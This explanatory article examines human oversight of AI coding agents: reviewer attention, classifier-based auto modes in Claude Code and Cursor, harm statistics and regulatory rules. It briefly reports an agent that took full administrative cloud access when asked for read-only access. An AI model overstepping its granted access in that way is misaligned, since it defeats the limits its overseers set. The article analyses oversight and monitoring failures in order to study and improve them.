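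Rewards can influence attention too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, although target frequency had a stronger effect. Paying reviewers by the number of cases they finish gives them a reason to pay less attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing case-count targets and rewarding good reviews instead. Companies may resist, because careful checking can cancel out the time an agent saves. American Banker gives the hypothetical example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

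To preserve skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend practising regularly with the AI switched off and measuring people's performance separately with and without it. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of the analysed colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, but they detected fewer adenomas in those than before. If AI caused the fall, unassisted work alone was not enough to prevent it. Practice may work better with feedback, which a doctor who misses an adenoma rarely gets.

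In the research pipeline, a reviewer could extract the figures from a few papers each week without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two sets and check any differences against the source. This would give the reviewer practice and feedback, and provide an independent second reading of those papers.

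## Should automated checks replace a person's approval of each action?

Most measures for keeping reviewers attentive assume that reviewers see only a few cases. Coding agents, however, have usually asked the user to approve one command after another. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking for these approvals by default for many users of Claude Code. Critics of such changes argue that companies should improve human review instead of removing it. The changes also raise the question of who is responsible for a harmful action that no person approved.

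### The change of default

From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier screens risky actions, and the user hears about a risky action mainly when the agent can't find a safe way forward. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to switch auto mode on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

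Auto mode is in some ways stricter than the approvals it replaced. The broad exemptions many users had written, such as letting anything run through Python, don't apply, so the classifier screens those commands too. Auto mode also blocks some actions that a user could have approved before. For instance, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to send private code or passwords to an outside destination.

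Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

### Did manual approval prevent more harm?

The experiment with 1,053 testers used planted commands, so Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database and 10 meant damage such as leaking a company's entire source code. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

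Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4), auto mode would be the more harmful of the two. For example, if they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 auto mode sessions (2.4% of 3,000). Flag rates could differ this much if a blocked command can trigger a flag, because the flagged auto mode sessions would then include many in which the classifier had already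 prevented the harm.

Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make it look worse than it is. Nearly half of users had exempted some commands from approval, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt. In that case, the 6.3% describes manual mode as people use it, but is weaker evidence of what happens when someone reads a prompt.

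Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either. With 100 in each group, the result would be about six harmful sessions against two, which could easily be chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000 in each group. The announcement also leaves out how often human graders agreed with the model's scores.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because its newer models are worth more to customers who can leave them running for hours. It reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

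The session data is weak evidence alone because users chose their own mode, but the controlled experiment avoids that problem and supports the same conclusion. Auto mode is probably at least as safe for everyday coding as the approvals it replaced. That is a low standard, but it is the one Anthropic set when it aimed to match or beat "an average user clicking through prompts". Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

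### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has made a similar change for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that many commands are already on an approved list or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage. A small classifier model reviews the rest. If the agent tries to run a script, the classifier can open the file and read what the script does before deciding.

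The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked.

These figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but that doesn't show it is safe, because a classifier that approved everything would never interrupt them. Gomes and McPeak's team tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from employees' sessions and on invented dangerous cases. They also reran the same cases to find any with inconsistent verdicts. But they don't publish a catch rate or any data on harm, so we can't tell whether Auto-review is safer than the approvals it replaced.

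### What would a person add?

A developer could keep both safeguards by having the classifier screen every action and a person approve whatever passes. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have stopped only 6 more of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one more dangerous command, which would take roughly 240 hours at five seconds a prompt. The approvals would be worthwhile if each additional command stopped prevented, on average, damage worth more than 240 hours of work, which is plausible for a bank's payment system but not for most coding projects.

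Mitchell and colleagues would object to using the testers' performance as a measure of what people can do. They argue that oversight is poor because designers neglect the overseer. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. Companies tell users to double-check the agent's work but give them almost none of the tools they need.

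The test of approval screens by Hossain and colleagues gives this argument some support, since people caught more unsafe requests when the screen explained the consequences. But the better screen doesn't justify requiring approval for every action. People using it had a 76% catch rate and took a median of 33 seconds per request. Even at those rates, each extra catch would take about 12,000 requests and 110 hours. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because unsafe requests would be far rarer than in that test. Better design is a good reason to ask a person about selected actions, but a much weaker reason to ask about all of them.

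Mitchell and colleagues don't defend approval of every action either. They propose limits within which an agent can act without asking, so users can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. They also recommend automatic checks, but only as a supplement to human review. Testing an agent before release can't cover every sequence of actions it might take, so they conclude that someone has to assess its behaviour while it works.

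Mitchell and colleagues also respond to two arguments for relying less on people. The first is that users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. The second is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail.

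Supporters of automated checks can reply that a well-designed prompt is useful only if people leave it switched on. A quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. For those engineers, the realistic alternative to auto mode's classifier may have been no check. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one block.

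People know what they meant, an advantage that Anthropic's experiment could not measure because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester wanted. In real work, the classifier often missed dangerous actions because it misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user would know. A person may therefore add more in practice than the 6 extra catches in the experiment, especially if the agent asks a specific question ("Do you want to overwrite the shared history?") when an action is dangerous and the request is ambiguous. Such a question would not help when the classifier is confident, but wrong, that the user has agreed.

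Nobody appears to have compared auto mode with the system its critics recommend, in which people see a few well-explained requests. Anthropic's evidence covers only the kind of approval that both sides consider poor.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Approval catches errors, but it also identifies who made the decision, which can be unfair to that person. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest an automated system's failure takes the blame, even if they had little control over it. The term compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A developer who approves `setup.py` as the sixtieth prompt of the day would be in this position.

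*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, adds that blaming the last person to approve something can distract from fixing the system. It mentions that Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Such a rule could work well if the senior engineers have time to read the changes and can refuse them without being criticised for delay, but otherwise it mostly determines who gets blamed.

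Ben Green argued more broadly in 2022 that requiring people to oversee government algorithms when they can't do the job makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the vendor and the agency shift the blame to the overseer. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

Green's argument is sometimes a reason to drop human approval, but it also applies to automated checks. A company whose classifier blocks 89% of dangerous commands could conclude that it is safe to give an agent access to its customer database. If the agent doesn't need that access, removing it is safer than relying on human approval or an automated check.

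Mitchell and colleagues cite Green as one of the few who ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system. They are more hopeful than Green that better design can achieve it. Their proposals on reviewers' incentives would also make it fairer to hold a reviewer responsible.

Removing approval spares the user blame for failures they had little control over, but it can leave nobody clearly responsible. The user never saw the action, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". It seems fairest to hold responsible whoever decides what the agent can access and which checks it runs under. That is often not the developer using the agent, since a company's administrators can make auto mode the default for everyone or turn it off.

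### What do official rules require?

Rules and official guidance mostly call for effective oversight of the system as a whole. The table compares the EU's AI Act, two documents from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks and insurers there, and guidance that followed an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) is a framework that MAS developed with financial companies.

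| Document | Status | Does a person have to approve every action? | Does it ask for evidence that human oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law for high-risk systems | No, with one exception for biometric identification | It requires effective oversight but sets no test |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Regulator's expectations of all financial institutions | No, controls depend on the risk | It asks firms to review their controls regularly |
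| SAFR | Voluntary reference model | No, software checks every action and sends some to a person | It requires a record of each decision, but not a measured catch rate |
| International guidance on agents | Voluntary | No, people decide at chosen points | It asks for evidence about the agent's performance |

**Article 14** covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, so most coding agents fall outside it. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The law also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The experiment with professional aircrews suggests that awareness is a weak defence.

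The exception covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for some police and border work.

Developers must document their assessment of the oversight measures a system needs, but Article 14 doesn't require them to measure how many errors real overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar criticism of governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. Legislators postponed Article 14, along with the logging rules in Article 12, from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028.

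SAFR comes closest to replacing a person's approval of each action. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Software checks the agent's identity and authority, and whether the action complies with the institution's rules and risk limits. According to Fintech News Singapore, it can execute the action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed with a flag for later monitoring. Flagging suits actions that a bank can reverse. A routine payment to a known supplier might go straight through, while a large transfer to a new account might wait for a member of staff. MAS states that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, so banks don't have to adopt it.

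The MAS guidelines carry more weight. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that the guidelines include human oversight among several controls, such as testing and monitoring, that should match the risk. MAS issued them on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stronger controls. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that another company built or operates.

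A November 2025 draft of the guidelines was more specific about human weaknesses. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, the draft called for oversight to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and for firms to document interventions. A log of interventions is useful, but a reviewer who never intervenes may have had nothing to correct or may not have been looking. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would help a bank tell the difference. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

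Outside finance, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) insists that people remain accountable for what agents do. In its framework, IMDA asks organisations to decide which actions need human approval, and suggests requiring it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and actions subject to limits the user has set.

According to the international guidance, which had input from AI companies, academics and government safety institutes, people can't approve every step of a long task, and approval fatigue is a sign that such approval is already under strain. The guidance recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

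This resembles the way complacency develops, except that the organisation bases the decision on performance data instead of a reviewer's impression. But fewer approvals produce less data about errors, so the organisation would need to continue random audits and be willing to restore approvals if the error rate rose. The guidance also focuses on whether the agent has earned more freedom, so an organisation could follow it and still not know whether the people approving the remaining actions would catch a mistake.

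In The Business Times, the MongoDB executive suggests that banks test more directly whether each human checkpoint reduces the risk it is meant to control. A bank could record how often reviewers catch serious problems or change a proposed action, and how often they only add delay. The executive accepts that a bank may need to keep some checkpoints for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.
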